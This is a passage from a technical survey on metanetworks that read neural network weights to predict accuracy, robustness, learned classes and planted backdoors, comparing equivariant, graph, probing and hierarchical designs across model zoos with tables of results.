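A layer is equivariant if reordering its input reorders its output in the same way. For example, an equivariant layer can take a list of biases, multiply each bias by a learned number a, and add b times the sum of the original biases, where b is also learned. If a = 2 and b = 1, the biases (−1, 4), whose sum is 3, become (1, 11), and the swapped biases (4, −1) become (11, 1).

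The layers of Navon and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues extend this to weight matrices. For the weight w that runs from neuron k to neuron j, the new value is a weighted sum of

- w itself;
- the sum of all weights leaving k, and the sum of all weights entering j;
- the sum of the weights entering k from the layer before, and of those leaving j for the layer after;
- the total of each weight matrix in the network.

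The coefficients differ between layers but are the same for all neurons in a layer, so the metanetwork cannot favour any position. Zhou et al. prove that when all neurons can be reordered, including inputs and outputs, every linear equivariant layer on the weight matrices has this form. However, input and output neurons have fixed meanings, so a practical metanetwork either marks them or uses a more general layer for them. After several such layers, it sums over the neurons to get a description that does not depend on their order.

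An equivariant model classified the MNIST image networks with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 59.0% for alignment. Equivariance helped less in predicting a network's accuracy. On the zoos of Unterthiner's group, the better of Zhou's two designs ranked CIFAR-10 networks with a Kendall's τ of 0.934, compared with 0.915 for StatNN. On SVHN, it reached 0.931, compared with 0.843 for StatNN.

The number of coefficients in an equivariant layer does not depend on the width of the input network's hidden layers. An ordinary linear layer that maps 4,970 weights to 4,970 new values needs 24.7 million coefficients, while the number in an equivariant layer depends mainly on how many layers the input network has. Memory use still grows with the size of the input network, because every equivariant layer produces at least one value for each of that network's weights. Zhou's group name this as an obstacle to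 processing very large networks. Equivariant layers also have to be derived separately for each kind of architecture.

### Neurons as nodes, weights as edges

Graph metanetworks avoid most of that derivation. Kofinas, Knyazev and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, turn each neuron into a node that carries its bias, and each weight into the feature of an edge between two nodes. Lim, Maron and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures*, use a similar graph with an extra node for the biases of each layer. A graph neural network then repeats a step of the form

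vᵢ ← φ(vᵢ, Σⱼ ψ(vᵢ, vⱼ, wᵢⱼ)),

where vᵢ describes neuron i, the sum runs over its neighbours j, and φ and ψ are small learned networks. A similar step updates the edges. The order of the terms in a sum does not matter, so the whole procedure is equivariant. Input and output neurons get individual labels because they are not interchangeable.

In a graph of every computation, a 2 × 2 convolutional filter applied to a 32 × 32 image contributes about a thousand copies of each of its four weights. Lim's group therefore builds a graph in which each weight appears once.

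A single graph metanetwork can process networks of different architectures. Lim's group tested this on about 30,000 image classifiers of five types, with 970 to 87,658 weights each. Trained on half of them, the metanetwork predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.975, against 0.957 for a design from Eilertsen's group that takes flattened weights as input. With a tenth of the training data, the scores were 0.918 and 0.810. When the test networks were wider than any in training, the graph metanetwork scored 0.768 and the flattened design −0.134, which is worse than always predicting the average accuracy. Equivariance thus helped most when training networks were few or unlike the test networks.

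A graph still has to represent the symmetries correctly. According to Kozyra and Bronstein, the graph that Kofinas and colleagues use for attention layers allows some reorderings that change the function and excludes others that preserve it.

The memory a metanetwork needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights in its input network. Kozyra and Bronstein measured memory use for a single training step, using input networks with random weights. A metanetwork of the kind Kofinas and colleagues proposed, with about 0.2 million weights of its own, needed 2.2 GiB for a transformer with 1 million weights and 20.6 GiB for one with 10 million. The version by Lim's group needed 4.0 and 37.8 GiB. Letting every neuron attend to every other takes even more memory, because a transformer with 85 million weights has about 84,000 neurons and so 7 billion pairs. Kozyra and Bronstein use attention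 only between groups of neurons that have to be reordered together, and the same transformer has only 301 of these groups. Their method needed 3.8 GiB for a transformer with 10 million weights. Hierarchical graph metanetworks similarly reduce memory use by merging neurons into layers and blocks.

### Probing the whole network

Describing a network by its responses avoids the problems of neuron order and rescaling altogether. Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, pass k learned probes p₁, …, p_k through a network f and give the outputs to a classifier C:

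ŷ = C(f(p₁), …, f(p_k)).

With 128 probes on Fashion-MNIST image networks, learning the probes directly gave 80.8% accuracy, lower than the 85.6% from randomly chosen probes. Kahana's group suspected overfitting, so they had one shared network generate all the probes, so that useful patterns could carry over from one probe to another. This generator raised accuracy to 87.7%. It contains only linear layers because nonlinear ones overfitted more.

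The next table compares the methods. The two middle columns use the image networks of Navon's group, and the last column uses the CIFAR-10 zoo of Unterthiner's group. The scores in the first three rows and the score for Navon's design come from Navon and colleagues. The scores for Zhou's layers and for the metanetwork that also handles rescaling come from Kozyra and Bronstein, and the rest come from Kahana and colleagues.

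| Metanetwork | MNIST images | Fashion-MNIST images | CIFAR-10 zoo, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 17.6% | 19.9% | – |
| Plain network, reordered copies | 29.3% | 22.8% | – |
| Plain network, aligned inputs | 59.0% | 47.8% | – |
| Layer statistics (StatNN) | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 |
| Equivariant layers (Navon) | 85.7% | 67.1% | – |
| Equivariant layers (Zhou) | 79.1% | 68.9% | 0.934 |
| Graph with attention, no probes | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 |
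| Graph with attention, 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 |
| Graph that also handles rescaling | 96.6% | 80.5% | 0.941 |
| 128 probes, learned directly | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 |
| 128 probes from a linear generator | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 |

StatNN comes close to the best methods at ranking networks by accuracy but is far behind at recognising images. The choice of metanetwork matters much more when the label depends on the details of the function.

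Probing has an unusual advantage with image networks, because each probe reads the brightness at one point. With 128 points, the classifier receives about a sixth of a 784-pixel image, and Kahana's group note that a person can recognise the digits from the points their method picks. Confidence partly explains why probing also predicts accuracy well. On another collection of small CIFAR-10 networks, the more accurate networks gave more confident answers. A classifier that used only the entropy of each response, a measure of how unsure the network is, ranked the networks by accuracy with a τ of 0.877, compared with 0.932 for the full responses.

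Probing a network takes only the computation needed to run it. Kahana's group counted 3.4 billion arithmetic operations for probing a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 networks, against 94.6 billion for the graph metanetwork. But learning the probes requires gradients through the whole input network, with several networks in each batch, so the group expected large models to need a further solution. The outputs must also mean the same thing in every network, which rules out collections of classifiers with different classes, such as those in public repositories.

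### What the proofs establish

A design that gives the same answer for every ordering might be unable to represent some useful predictions. Early proofs addressed this concern for particular designs. Navon and colleagues showed that their layers, given a network's weights and an input, can approximate the network's output to any desired accuracy. Lim and colleagues proved that graph metanetworks can do the same for any network without loops, provided the graph contains every computation. For fully connected networks, graph metanetworks can also reproduce StatNN.

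Dayan and colleagues (ICML 2026) compared six designs for fully connected networks of a fixed architecture. Five, including those of Navon, Zhou, Lim and Kofinas, can represent exactly the same predictions. The sixth, which uses attention, matches them if no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases. Differences in score between these designs must therefore come from how easily they learn or from their size, not from what they can represent.

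Their main theorem for prediction concerns properties that depend only on a network's function, such as its accuracy on a given distribution of inputs. Let Ψ be any such property that varies continuously, K any closed and bounded set of weight vectors, and ε any positive error. Then some metanetwork Φ satisfies

|Ψ(f_θ) − Φ(θ)| < ε for every θ in K.

The proof relies on these metanetworks being able to simulate the input network's forward pass on any input. If they all give the same output for two weight vectors, those vectors must therefore compute the same function. By an approximation theorem, the metanetworks can approximate any continuous property that is equal for all such pairs of weight vectors.

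The theorem does not extend to every property that reordering preserves. Suppose four neurons feed four others, each neuron has two connections of weight 1, and the neurons in each layer are otherwise identical. The connections can form one ring of eight neurons, which gives a weight matrix of rank 3, or two rings of four, which give a matrix of rank 2. Every neuron has the same surroundings in both networks, so passing messages between neighbours gives the same result for both. The counterexample by Dayan's group works similarly.

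Distinct biases remove this exception. Sorting the neurons in each layer by bias then gives every network one standard order, and an ordinary neural network can approximate any continuous function of the sorted weights. Training almost never produces exactly equal biases, although heavy rounding, such as storing each weight in very few bits, makes ties more likely.

These results prove that a suitable metanetwork exists, but they don't show whether training will find it or how many examples that would take. Trained metanetworks can fall far short of what is possible in theory. In 2024, Shamsian and colleagues reported results for recognising 3D shapes from the weights of networks that stored them. On ModelNet40, a standard collection of shapes, the best metanetwork was right 16% of the time, while networks that received the shapes as sets of points reached 90%.

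### Networks that are not reorderings of each other

Two networks related by an exact symmetry give identical outputs for every input. In *Model Zoos*, ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seeds disagreed on some test images, so a typical pair cannot be reorderings of each other. A metanetwork therefore cannot treat them as identical just by ignoring symmetries.

Alignment makes separately trained networks more compatible. Han and colleagues cite findings that, after accounting for reordering, training runs from different starts end in the same low-error region, so averaging the aligned networks does not raise the error. However, two networks in the same region can still have very different weights even after alignment, and a metanetwork has to handle those differences.

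To measure how much this matters, Navon's group trained up to ten networks for each Fashion-MNIST image, each from a different random start, and gave them to their equivariant metanetwork. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.1% with one network per image to 75.1% with ten. The metanetwork already treats networks that differ only in the order of their neurons as the same, so the gain must have come from other differences between the networks.

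Shamsian and colleagues tested such a metanetwork on new networks that stored images from its training set. It did only slightly better on these than on networks for unfamiliar images, so most of its difficulty seems to come from the variation between networks that store the same image. Shrinking the metanetwork did not help, which suggests that the problem was a lack of varied examples rather than too much capacity.

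Some of this variation comes from symmetries that the metanetwork did not handle. The image networks use the sine function, so they can also differ by sign flips and shifts of π. Handling such symmetries seems to help. On Fashion-MNIST, the graph metanetwork that also accounts for rescaling, which for sine networks means sign flips, scored about six points higher than the one by Kofinas and colleagues. *Equivariant Polynomial Functional Networks* (2024) describes equivariant layers for the same combination of reordering, rescaling and sign flips. Networks that only approximate the same image still compute different functions, though, so symmetries cannot explain all of their differences.

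More training data can teach a metanetwork to ignore the remaining differences between equivalent weights. Shamsian's group generated extra data by aligning pairs of networks and blending their weights and labels. Together with other augmentations, this improved accuracy by up to 18%, about as much as using ten times the training data. They also compared two datasets of 10,000 image networks. One network for each of 10,000 images led to about the same accuracy as ten networks for each of 1,000 images, so training another network on an old image from a new random start helped about as much as adding a new image. Each additional start requires a full training run, which is practical for a network that stores one small picture but not for a large language model.

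## Studies of larger networks trained from scratch

A network with 5,000 weights can learn little about photographs, so small size alone might explain the weak results on the early zoos. Testing this requires large networks, each trained from its own random starting weights. Training them takes a lot of compute, and a metanetwork that takes in all the weights as one vector cannot process them. Since 2024, several groups have built zoos of such networks and metanetworks that can process them. Accuracy was about as predictable in those with 11 million weights as in tiny networks.

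### Cutting a network into tokens

SANE (Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings) handles a large network by reading it in pieces. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, kept the encoder, decoder and two-part loss of hyper-representations but applied them to short stretches of weights:

1. Align each network's neurons with those of one reference network.
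2. Arrange each layer's weights in a matrix with one row per output channel, and cut every row into tokens of a fixed length, padding with zeros where needed.
3. Give each token three numbers: its position in the whole network, its layer, and its position within that layer.
4. Train the encoder and decoder on random windows of consecutive tokens, with a separate code for each token.
5. To predict a property, encode the whole network window by window, average the codes of all its tokens, and fit a linear model to the averages.

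Suppose a token holds 288 numbers. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels has 64 rows of 576 weights, which makes 128 tokens. A ResNet-18 makes about 50,000 tokens. The memory needed for training depends on the length of the window, not on the size of the network. Networks with different architectures become sequences of different lengths.

On zoos of ResNet-18 networks, a linear model using SANE codes predicted test accuracy with an R² of 0.88 for CIFAR-10, 0.92 for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 0.80 for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes). The same kind of model using layer statistics did about as well. For the generalisation gap, the two methods' R² values were within 0.03 of each other on all three zoos. On small CIFAR-10 networks, layer statistics predicted accuracy better, with an R² of 0.97 against 0.89 for SANE codes.

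SANE also predicted the training epoch with an R² of at least 0.98. Much of its success in predicting accuracy therefore probably came from estimating how long a network had trained, as in the small zoos that vary only the seed.

SANE was more clearly useful for generating weights. Given a few partly trained example networks, it produced ResNet-18s that classified CIFAR-10 images with 68% accuracy before any training, compared with 10% for random weights. According to Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, researchers have since adapted SANE to merge models and to match networks with datasets. Others have trained it on models downloaded from public repositories.

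### Mixing zoos trained on different images

Each SANE model in the 2024 experiments learned from a single zoo. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, trained one on several zoos at once. The scale of the weights differs between layers and between zoos, and without a correction the decoder reconstructs the weights in small-weight layers too close to their average. Falk's group therefore divided each token's reconstruction error by the standard deviation of the original token, leaving out the padding.

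They then generated ResNet-18s for five image datasets and measured their accuracy without further training. EuroSAT, the last of these, consists of satellite images.

| SANE trained on | Networks | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 zoo | 100 | 30.2% | 14.9% | 8.5% | 18.9% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-100 zoo | 100 | 18.5% | 8.1% | 4.8% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
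| Both zoos | 200 | 62.5% | 32.0% | 27.2% | 53.9% | 72.1% |

The mixed zoo is also twice as large, which accounts for part of the gain. When Falk and colleagues enlarged the single zoos to the same size, results from single zoos improved considerably but remained worse than those from the mixed zoo. In further tests with 50 to 300 networks from one to three zoos, adding networks from the same zoo stopped helping sooner than adding them from several. When there were few networks, spreading them over more zoos made the results worse.

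Mixing therefore helps to generate weights if there are enough networks. The gains extend to three datasets that SANE had not trained on, although SANE still received five example networks for each. Falk's group did not test whether mixing helps to predict properties. For fine-tuned models, Horwitz, Cavia and their co-authors found that adding models from other trees can make a metanetwork's predictions worse.

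The study also shows that separately trained networks remain quite different even after their neurons are aligned. Averaging the weights of several networks from the same zoo gave lower accuracy than a single network, and accuracy fell further as more networks were averaged. Aligning the neurons first helped only slightly. The more favorable findings that Han and colleagues cite evidently do not hold for every zoo.

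### Zoos that vary more than the seed

Kalogeropoulos's group criticise earlier zoos of large networks as benchmarks. The ResNet-18s in *Model Zoos* differ only in their seeds, so a metanetwork has to predict the effects of random noise rather than real differences in behaviour. An earlier zoo of vision transformers (ViTs), which treat an image as a sequence of patches, would have been more varied, but its creators released only a small fraction of the models.

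This criticism does not apply to the collection described in *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks* (Schürholt, Meynent et al., 2025). Its 12 zoos contain about 2,500 networks with 11,000 to 900 million weights, including 264 language models of the GPT-2 type. The researchers varied two quantities that they name after concepts in physics. "Temperature" is the noisiness of training, which they varied through the batch size or learning rate. "Load" is the amount of data relative to the network's capacity, which they varied mostly through the network's width. They trained three networks, each with a different random seed, at every combination of temperature and load. Networks at different combinations behave in qualitatively different ways, with some underfitting and others overfitting.

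In a pilot experiment, a linear model using layer statistics predicted the test accuracy of the ResNet-18s with an R² of 0.89 to 0.92 on three image datasets and 0.54 on CIFAR-10. It also predicted the curvature of the loss around the final weights, with an R² of 0.48 to 0.79. For predicting whether a path of low loss connects two networks, R² was between 0.52 and 0.81 on three datasets but −2.93 on CIFAR-100. Whether such a path exists depends on both networks, so the weights of one cannot fully determine it. As in the study by Städeli and colleagues, the model may predict accuracy partly by inferring a network's width.

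Kalogeropoulos and colleagues built four more zoos:

| Zoo | Networks | Weights per network | Starting weights | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1,600 | 11.2 million | Random, separate for each network | Learning rate, weight decay, seed |
| Backdoored ResNet-18 | 600 | 11.2 million | Random, shared with one clean network | Type of attack, share of poisoned images |
| ViT-S/16 | 728 | 21.7 million | Five pre-trained models | Pre-trained model, fine-tuning settings |
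| Varying ViT | 1,015 | 2.0 to 85.9 million | Parts of eight pre-trained models | Architecture, pre-trained model, fine-tuning settings |

The ResNet-18s were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, while the models in both ViT zoos were fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. To get ViTs of many sizes, the group cut smaller networks out of a large pre-trained one, keeping its first blocks and the parts with the largest weights, and then fine-tuned them. The largest networks in the collection therefore provide no evidence about random starting weights, but they can be used to compare familiar and unfamiliar pre-trained models.

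### Pooling neurons into layers and blocks

A flat graph metanetwork repeats every step of its computation for each weight. For an input network with L layers of width d, the memory it needs for training is proportional to

L · d² · K · w,

where K is the number of its own layers and w is their width. The hierarchical design of Kalogeropoulos's group runs one layer on the full graph and then merges the neurons in each layer of the input network into a single node. It merges each weight matrix into a single edge in the same way, using the mean, maximum and standard deviation of the learned features. Further layers work on this small graph, where their cost no longer depends on d. In a ResNet-18, pooling reduces 10,125 nodes and 1.4 million edges to 43 nodes and 50 edges. Another round merges layers into blocks and leaves 10 nodes. In a transformer, an intermediate level represents each attention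 head as one node.

Merging does not depend on the order of the neurons, so the predictions still respect permutation symmetry. StatNN and flat graph metanetworks are the two extremes of this design. StatNN summarises each layer immediately and passes no messages between layers, while a flat metanetwork summarises only at the end.

The flat metanetwork could have at most three layers for ResNet-18 and only one for ViT-S/16 on a GPU with 64 GB of memory. That single layer needed 51.8 GiB for a training step. A three-level hierarchical metanetwork needed 13.2 GiB when its first layer used a less memory-intensive operation, which updates each weight from the averages of its row, column and matrix. This version was also the only design tested that could process a ViT with 86 million weights on one such GPU. But its first layer still processes every weight, so memory use grows in proportion to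 the input network's size. At the same rate, a language model with seven billion weights would need roughly 4,000 GiB.

### Predicting accuracy, robustness and backdoors

The next table gives Kendall's τ, which measures how well each metanetwork ranked networks by accuracy. The hierarchical versions have the first layer that needs less computation. In the last column, the test networks have architectures not seen in training but are similar in size to the training networks.

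| Metanetwork | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | ResNet-18, all training data | ViT-S/16 (fine-tuned) | Varying ViT (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.677 | 0.837 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| SANE | 0.584 | 0.633 | – | – |
| Flat graph | 0.744 | 0.900 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| Hierarchical, two levels | 0.837 | 0.900 | 0.940 | 0.863 |
| Hierarchical, three levels | 0.860 | 0.899 | 0.929 | 0.849 |

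On the full ResNet-18 zoo, the flat and hierarchical metanetworks predict accuracy equally well, with an R² of about 0.95. The ResNet-18s have over 2,000 times as many weights as the networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, and each started from its own random weights, so neither large size nor separate starting weights prevents a metanetwork from predicting accuracy. The hierarchy helps when training data are scarce. SANE's low scores are harder to interpret because it had only about a fifth as much training data as in the 2024 study. Kalogeropoulos's group consider this shortage the main cause of the low scores.

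The flat metanetwork did poorly on ViT-S/16 partly because memory limited it to one layer. In a separate zoo of ViTs with only about 20,000 weights, where memory was not a problem, a flat metanetwork with eight layers matched the hierarchical one (τ of 0.916 against 0.919) but took more than twice as long to train.

Predicting accuracy still requires little detail about the weights. In one experiment, the group removed the layer that works on individual neurons and pooled the weights straight away. The results on ResNet-18 hardly changed, with a τ of 0.851 for a tenth of the training data and 0.898 for all of it, so passing messages between summaries of layers was enough. Even this message passing added little when predicting robustness, measured as the average error on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images. With the full ResNet-18 training set, StatNN had a τ of 0.864 and the best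 hierarchical metanetwork had 0.870.

The backdoor experiment used three ways of marking training images: a white patch in the corner, a faint version of the patch, and a slight warping of the whole image. Each poisoned network has a clean twin with the same seed and training settings, and the researchers kept twins together when they split the data. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a poisoned network higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

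A hierarchical metanetwork with attention between layers scored at least 0.999 for every attack. StatNN scored 0.986 to 0.999, though it missed 22% of the networks poisoned with the white patch. These backdoors evidently change even coarse statistics of the weights. The flat metanetwork detected the white patch (0.977) but did no better than guessing on the other two attacks. However, the attacker poisoned 5% to 50% of the training images, and each detector was tested on the same type of attack it was trained on. A subtler or unfamiliar attack could be much harder to detect.

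### Unfamiliar and larger architectures

Kozyra and Bronstein tested transfer between architectures without the complication of pre-training. They trained 1,200 ViTs on CIFAR-100, each from its own random weights. The ViTs covered 100 architectures and had between 0.11 and 9.1 million weights each. They trained every architecture with the same 12 recipes, which combined four amounts of training data with three learning rates. The metanetwork had to predict each network's average loss on each of 20 groups of classes for clean, blurred and noisy images, a total of 60 numbers per network.

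They kept all 12 networks of each architecture in the same data split, so the test architectures were new. Their metanetwork, which uses attention between groups of neurons, ranked the networks within each test architecture with an average τ of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the best graph metanetwork they tested. Both were trained on networks with at most 2.1 million weights. On test networks with 2.8 to 9.1 million weights, their metanetwork scored 0.75 and the graph metanetwork 0.58. Removing attention between distant parts of the network lowered the score of a smaller version of their metanetwork from 0.71 to 0.33 on test networks within the training size range.

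Ranking networks within an architecture mostly means identifying which of the 12 recipes produced each one, and all 12 occur in the training data. A metanetwork could do well by estimating how much data each network was trained on. Kozyra and Bronstein did not include StatNN in this comparison, so it is unclear how well simple statistics would have performed. They also trained each metanetwork only once. Their separate memory tests used only untrained transformers, with up to 355 million weights.

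Kalogeropoulos's group had less success with larger networks. They trained metanetworks on fine-tuned ViTs with up to 48 million weights and tested them on ViTs with 60 to 86 million. The hierarchical metanetwork's τ fell from 0.849 on unseen architectures of familiar size to 0.207 on the larger networks. StatNN ranked the larger networks better, with a τ of 0.445, but its R² was −1.1 because its estimates were too widely spread. The larger networks were also much more accurate than the training networks, averaging 83% against 55%, so the metanetworks had to predict accuracies they had rarely seen. Unlike Kozyra and Bronstein, the group ranked all architectures together. These differences make it impossible to tell whether the fine-tuned starting weights contributed to the drop.

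### Unfamiliar pre-trained models

In another experiment on the ViT-S/16 zoo, Kalogeropoulos's group trained metanetworks on models whose starting weights came from four of the five pre-trained models, and tested them on models that started from the fifth. All the models have the same size and architecture and learned the same task.

| Metanetwork | Familiar starting models, τ | Familiar starting models, ranked separately, τ | Unfamiliar starting model, τ | Unfamiliar starting model, R² |
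|---|---|---|---|---|
| StatNN | 0.855 | 0.600 | 0.003 | −0.05 |
| Flat graph | 0.821 | 0.627 | 0.109 | −0.38 |
| Hierarchical | 0.885 | 0.802 | 0.203 | −0.11 |

For networks fine-tuned from the held-out model, predicting the same average accuracy every time would have been better than any of the metanetworks. StatNN could not rank these networks at all. Even for starting models included in training, part of each metanetwork's score came from distinguishing between starting models, since the scores fell when the group ranked the networks from each one separately. The experiment held out only one pre-trained model, so the size of the drop in performance on that model may not be typical.

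The training sets explain why this result differs from the ResNet-18 results, where every test network also had starting weights that the metanetwork had never seen. The ResNet-18 training set covers 1,120 random starts, all drawn from the same distribution, while the ViT training set covers four pre-trained models. Pre-trained models also differ in their training data and methods. A metanetwork can learn from a thousand random starts which variation to ignore, but four pre-trained models give it very few examples of how a fifth might differ.

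Good results on a large random-start zoo are weak evidence that a metanetwork will work on models fine-tuned from an unfamiliar base model. The choice of labels also limits the evidence. Metanetworks have predicted accuracy, robustness, training progress and heavily planted backdoors on the larger random-start zoos, but none of these studies tested whether they can predict which classes a network has learned. The success of layer summaries in predicting accuracy gives little reason to expect that they would also reveal those classes.

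## Controlled experiments on shared starting weights

To isolate the effect of starting weights, Horwitz and colleagues trained two populations of networks that differed in nothing else. Their metanetworks had to predict which image classes each network had learned, which is a more detailed label than accuracy.

### One tree against many

The experiment had five steps:

1. Choose 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 at random, and then another 25 from those left over.
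2. Train one network on the 25 extra classes for a single epoch.
3. Make 500 copies of this network and train each copy on 25 classes drawn at random from the 50. These networks form one model tree.
4. Train another 500 networks in the same way, but start each from its own random weights.
5. For each population, fit a linear metanetwork that predicts which of the 50 classes a network learned.

The main text describes the networks as ResNet9s, which are small residual networks, but a figure caption describes them as vision transformers. Every network learned exactly half of the 50 classes, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The linear metanetwork had an accuracy of 0.844 on the single tree, or about 42 of the 50 classes, and 0.502 on the networks with separate starting weights.

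Both populations have the same architecture, so network size cannot explain the gap. The shared pre-training lasted only one epoch and used none of the 50 classes that the metanetwork had to recognise.

### Adding models from the same tree and from other trees

Horwitz's group then pre-trained four networks on the 25 extra classes and grew a tree from each. When they trained a metanetwork on more models from the same tree, its accuracy improved, which they call positive transfer. Adding models from other trees lowered its accuracy. The next table shows accuracy on the first tree as the training set grew.

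| Models in the training set | Trees they come from | Accuracy on the first tree |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1 | 0.844 |
| 700 | 2 | 0.752 |
| 1,050 | 3 | 0.686 |
| 1,400 | 4 | 0.724 |

The models from the first tree stayed in the training set throughout, so accuracy fell because of the added models, not because the metanetwork had fewer relevant examples. Accuracy recovered slightly with the fourth tree, but with only one score per row, it is hard to tell whether the recovery is meaningful.

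These four trees were about as similar as separate trees can be. Their roots had the same architecture and had trained on the same 25 classes for one epoch. Unlike the roots of public trees, they presumably differed only in their random starting weights and training noise.

In a final comparison, the group trained a separate metanetwork, or expert, for each tree, and this worked better than one metanetwork shared by all of them. Using experts requires knowing which tree a model belongs to. This is easy to find out because models from the same tree have similar weights, so the group assigned each model to the nearest cluster. The bigger drawback is that existing experts don't help with a model from a new tree, so someone has to produce labelled models from that tree and train another expert.

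### Weights as start plus change

A little algebra shows why a shared start helps. Write the final weights of network i as its starting weights plus the change that training made:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + Δᵢ.

For each class, a linear metanetwork multiplies every weight by a coefficient, adds up the products and adds a constant b. If w is the list of coefficients, the score is

w · θᵢ + b = w · θ₀,ᵢ + w · Δᵢ + b.

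All networks in one tree have the same θ₀, so the first term is a constant that b can cancel. The metanetwork's output then effectively depends only on the changes from θ₀. When networks start from different weights, the first term varies between them and carries no information about the classes.

In an invented example, training raises a certain weight by 0.02 if the classes include bears and lowers it by 0.02 otherwise.

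| Network | Learned bears? | Final weight, shared start of 0.10 | Own start | Final weight, own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.12 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| 2 | No | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | No | 0.08 | −0.38 | −0.40 |

A threshold of 0.10 separates the two groups when the networks share a start, but no threshold does when their starts differ, because the weights of the two networks that learned bears lie between those of the two that did not. If starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.3, the best guess from this one weight would be right only about 53% of the time.

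Real networks have many weights, which helps in principle. Suppose 10,000 of a network's 5 million weights carry the same signal. A metanetwork with ideal coefficients would almost never be wrong, even with separate starts, because the random starting values largely cancel when it adds up 10,000 weights. But it has to estimate the coefficients from examples. If it sets each coefficient to the difference between the two groups' average weights in a training set of 350 networks, it will be right only about 64% of the time, because the millions of uninformative weights also get small random coefficients. With 3,500 networks, it would be right about 88% of the time. Separate starts therefore make the signal harder to learn, but more training networks can partly make up for this.

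How training on bears changes a network's weights depends on its starting weights. The example makes the task look easier than it is by assuming that the same weights always change in the same direction. The neuron that comes to respond to fur may be the seventh in one network and the fortieth in another, and the two may not respond to quite the same thing. Subtracting the starting weights removes the first term of the score but does not solve this problem.

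This second problem probably matters more when there are only a few trees. Four trees have only four values of w · θ₀, and with many thousands of coefficients in the metanetwork, training could easily find coefficients that make all four values equal. The different starting values would therefore not necessarily have lowered accuracy by themselves when Horwitz's group mixed trees. More likely, the same class changed the weights differently in each tree, and the coefficients that the metanetwork learned for the other trees added noise to its predictions for the first tree.

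### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment shows that shared starting weights make a large difference to a linear metanetwork, but it is less clear which consequence of sharing them is responsible.

Neuron order is one possible explanation for the gap. Networks that start from the same weights begin with their neurons in the same order, and a short period of fine-tuning probably does little to change it, whereas networks with separate starts have no common order. Horwitz's group argue that reordering is unlikely to account for all nuisance variation, since neurons and layers can play different roles in different models. That is plausible, but the comparison does not test it. They could have tested it by aligning the neurons of the separately started networks, or by giving those networks to an equivariant metanetwork, and checking how much of the gap remained. Training a linear metanetwork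 on the differences between final and starting weights would have shown how much of the gap comes from the starting values.

The score of 0.502 also applies only to a linear metanetwork with a few hundred training examples. Even when networks have separate starting weights, other metanetworks predict some labels well, such as the digits stored in small image networks or the accuracy of ResNet-18s. A stronger metanetwork, perhaps with more examples, might also have predicted the classes better than chance.

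The networks in the single tree shared both their random starting weights and an epoch of pre-training, and either could have made their changes comparable. Kwok and colleagues found that networks are most sensitive to small disturbances early in training, so one shared epoch may carry all the copies past the stage at which they would otherwise drift apart. A third population could separate the two effects if its networks shared their random starting weights but trained on their own classes from the start.

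### Shared seeds without pre-training

Some older zoos come close to this third population. A random seed fixes the numbers a program draws, so two networks with the same seed, architecture and initialisation method start from identical weights. In their 2021 study, Schürholt and colleagues compared zoos that reuse seeds with zoos that draw new ones. All the networks were small CNNs with 2,464 weights, trained from scratch on MNIST with varying activation functions, initialisation methods and learning rates. The table gives the R² of a linear model that predicts accuracy from each of three kinds of input.

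| Seeds in the zoo | Raw weights | Layer statistics | Learned codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed for all networks | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.895 |
| A new seed for each network | −0.06 | 0.601 | 0.857 |
| The same five seeds for every combination of settings | 0.577 | 0.751 | 0.794 |
| Five new seeds for every combination of settings | −0.13 | 0.745 | 0.825 |

A linear model on raw weights does fairly well with repeated seeds, even though the networks share no pre-training, but with new seeds it does worse than always predicting the average. Hyper-representations, which are learned codes for the weights, work almost equally well either way. But the weights were much harder to compress with new seeds. In a reference test on the zoos with one network per combination, the R² for rebuilding unseen networks was 0.729 with repeated seeds and 0.372 with new ones.

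The later *Model Zoos* collection shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Schürholt and colleagues trained eight pairs of CNN zoos on six image datasets. One zoo in each pair reuses ten fixed seeds, and the other draws seeds at random. A linear model predicted accuracy from raw weights with an R² of 0.62 to 0.84 in the fixed-seed zoos. In the random-seed zoos, R² was at most 0.50 and was negative in five of the eight. When the model used layer statistics instead, R² differed by less than 0.04 within every pair. Layer statistics discard the position of each weight within its layer, so a common starting point makes little difference to them.

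These results suggest that a shared random start can help a linear metanetwork without any pre-training, but part of the benefit may come from a shortcut. When the seed is fixed, the initialisation method determines the starting weights, so a metanetwork that recognises the start can infer the method, which partly predicts how well training went. In the MNIST zoos of the later collection, the initialisation method could be identified from raw weights 94.3% of the time with fixed seeds and 42.6% with random ones. The 2021 paper warns that a seed shared across models "might create shortcuts in the weight space".

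The model tree from Horwitz's group has no such shortcut, because all its networks share the same starting weights and their classes were drawn at random. The seed zoos are therefore weaker evidence that weights reveal what a network has learned. They show that repeated starting weights make accuracy and training settings easier to predict, but they do not show whether anyone could read the learned classes from networks that share only a seed.

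### A common base for networks that store shapes

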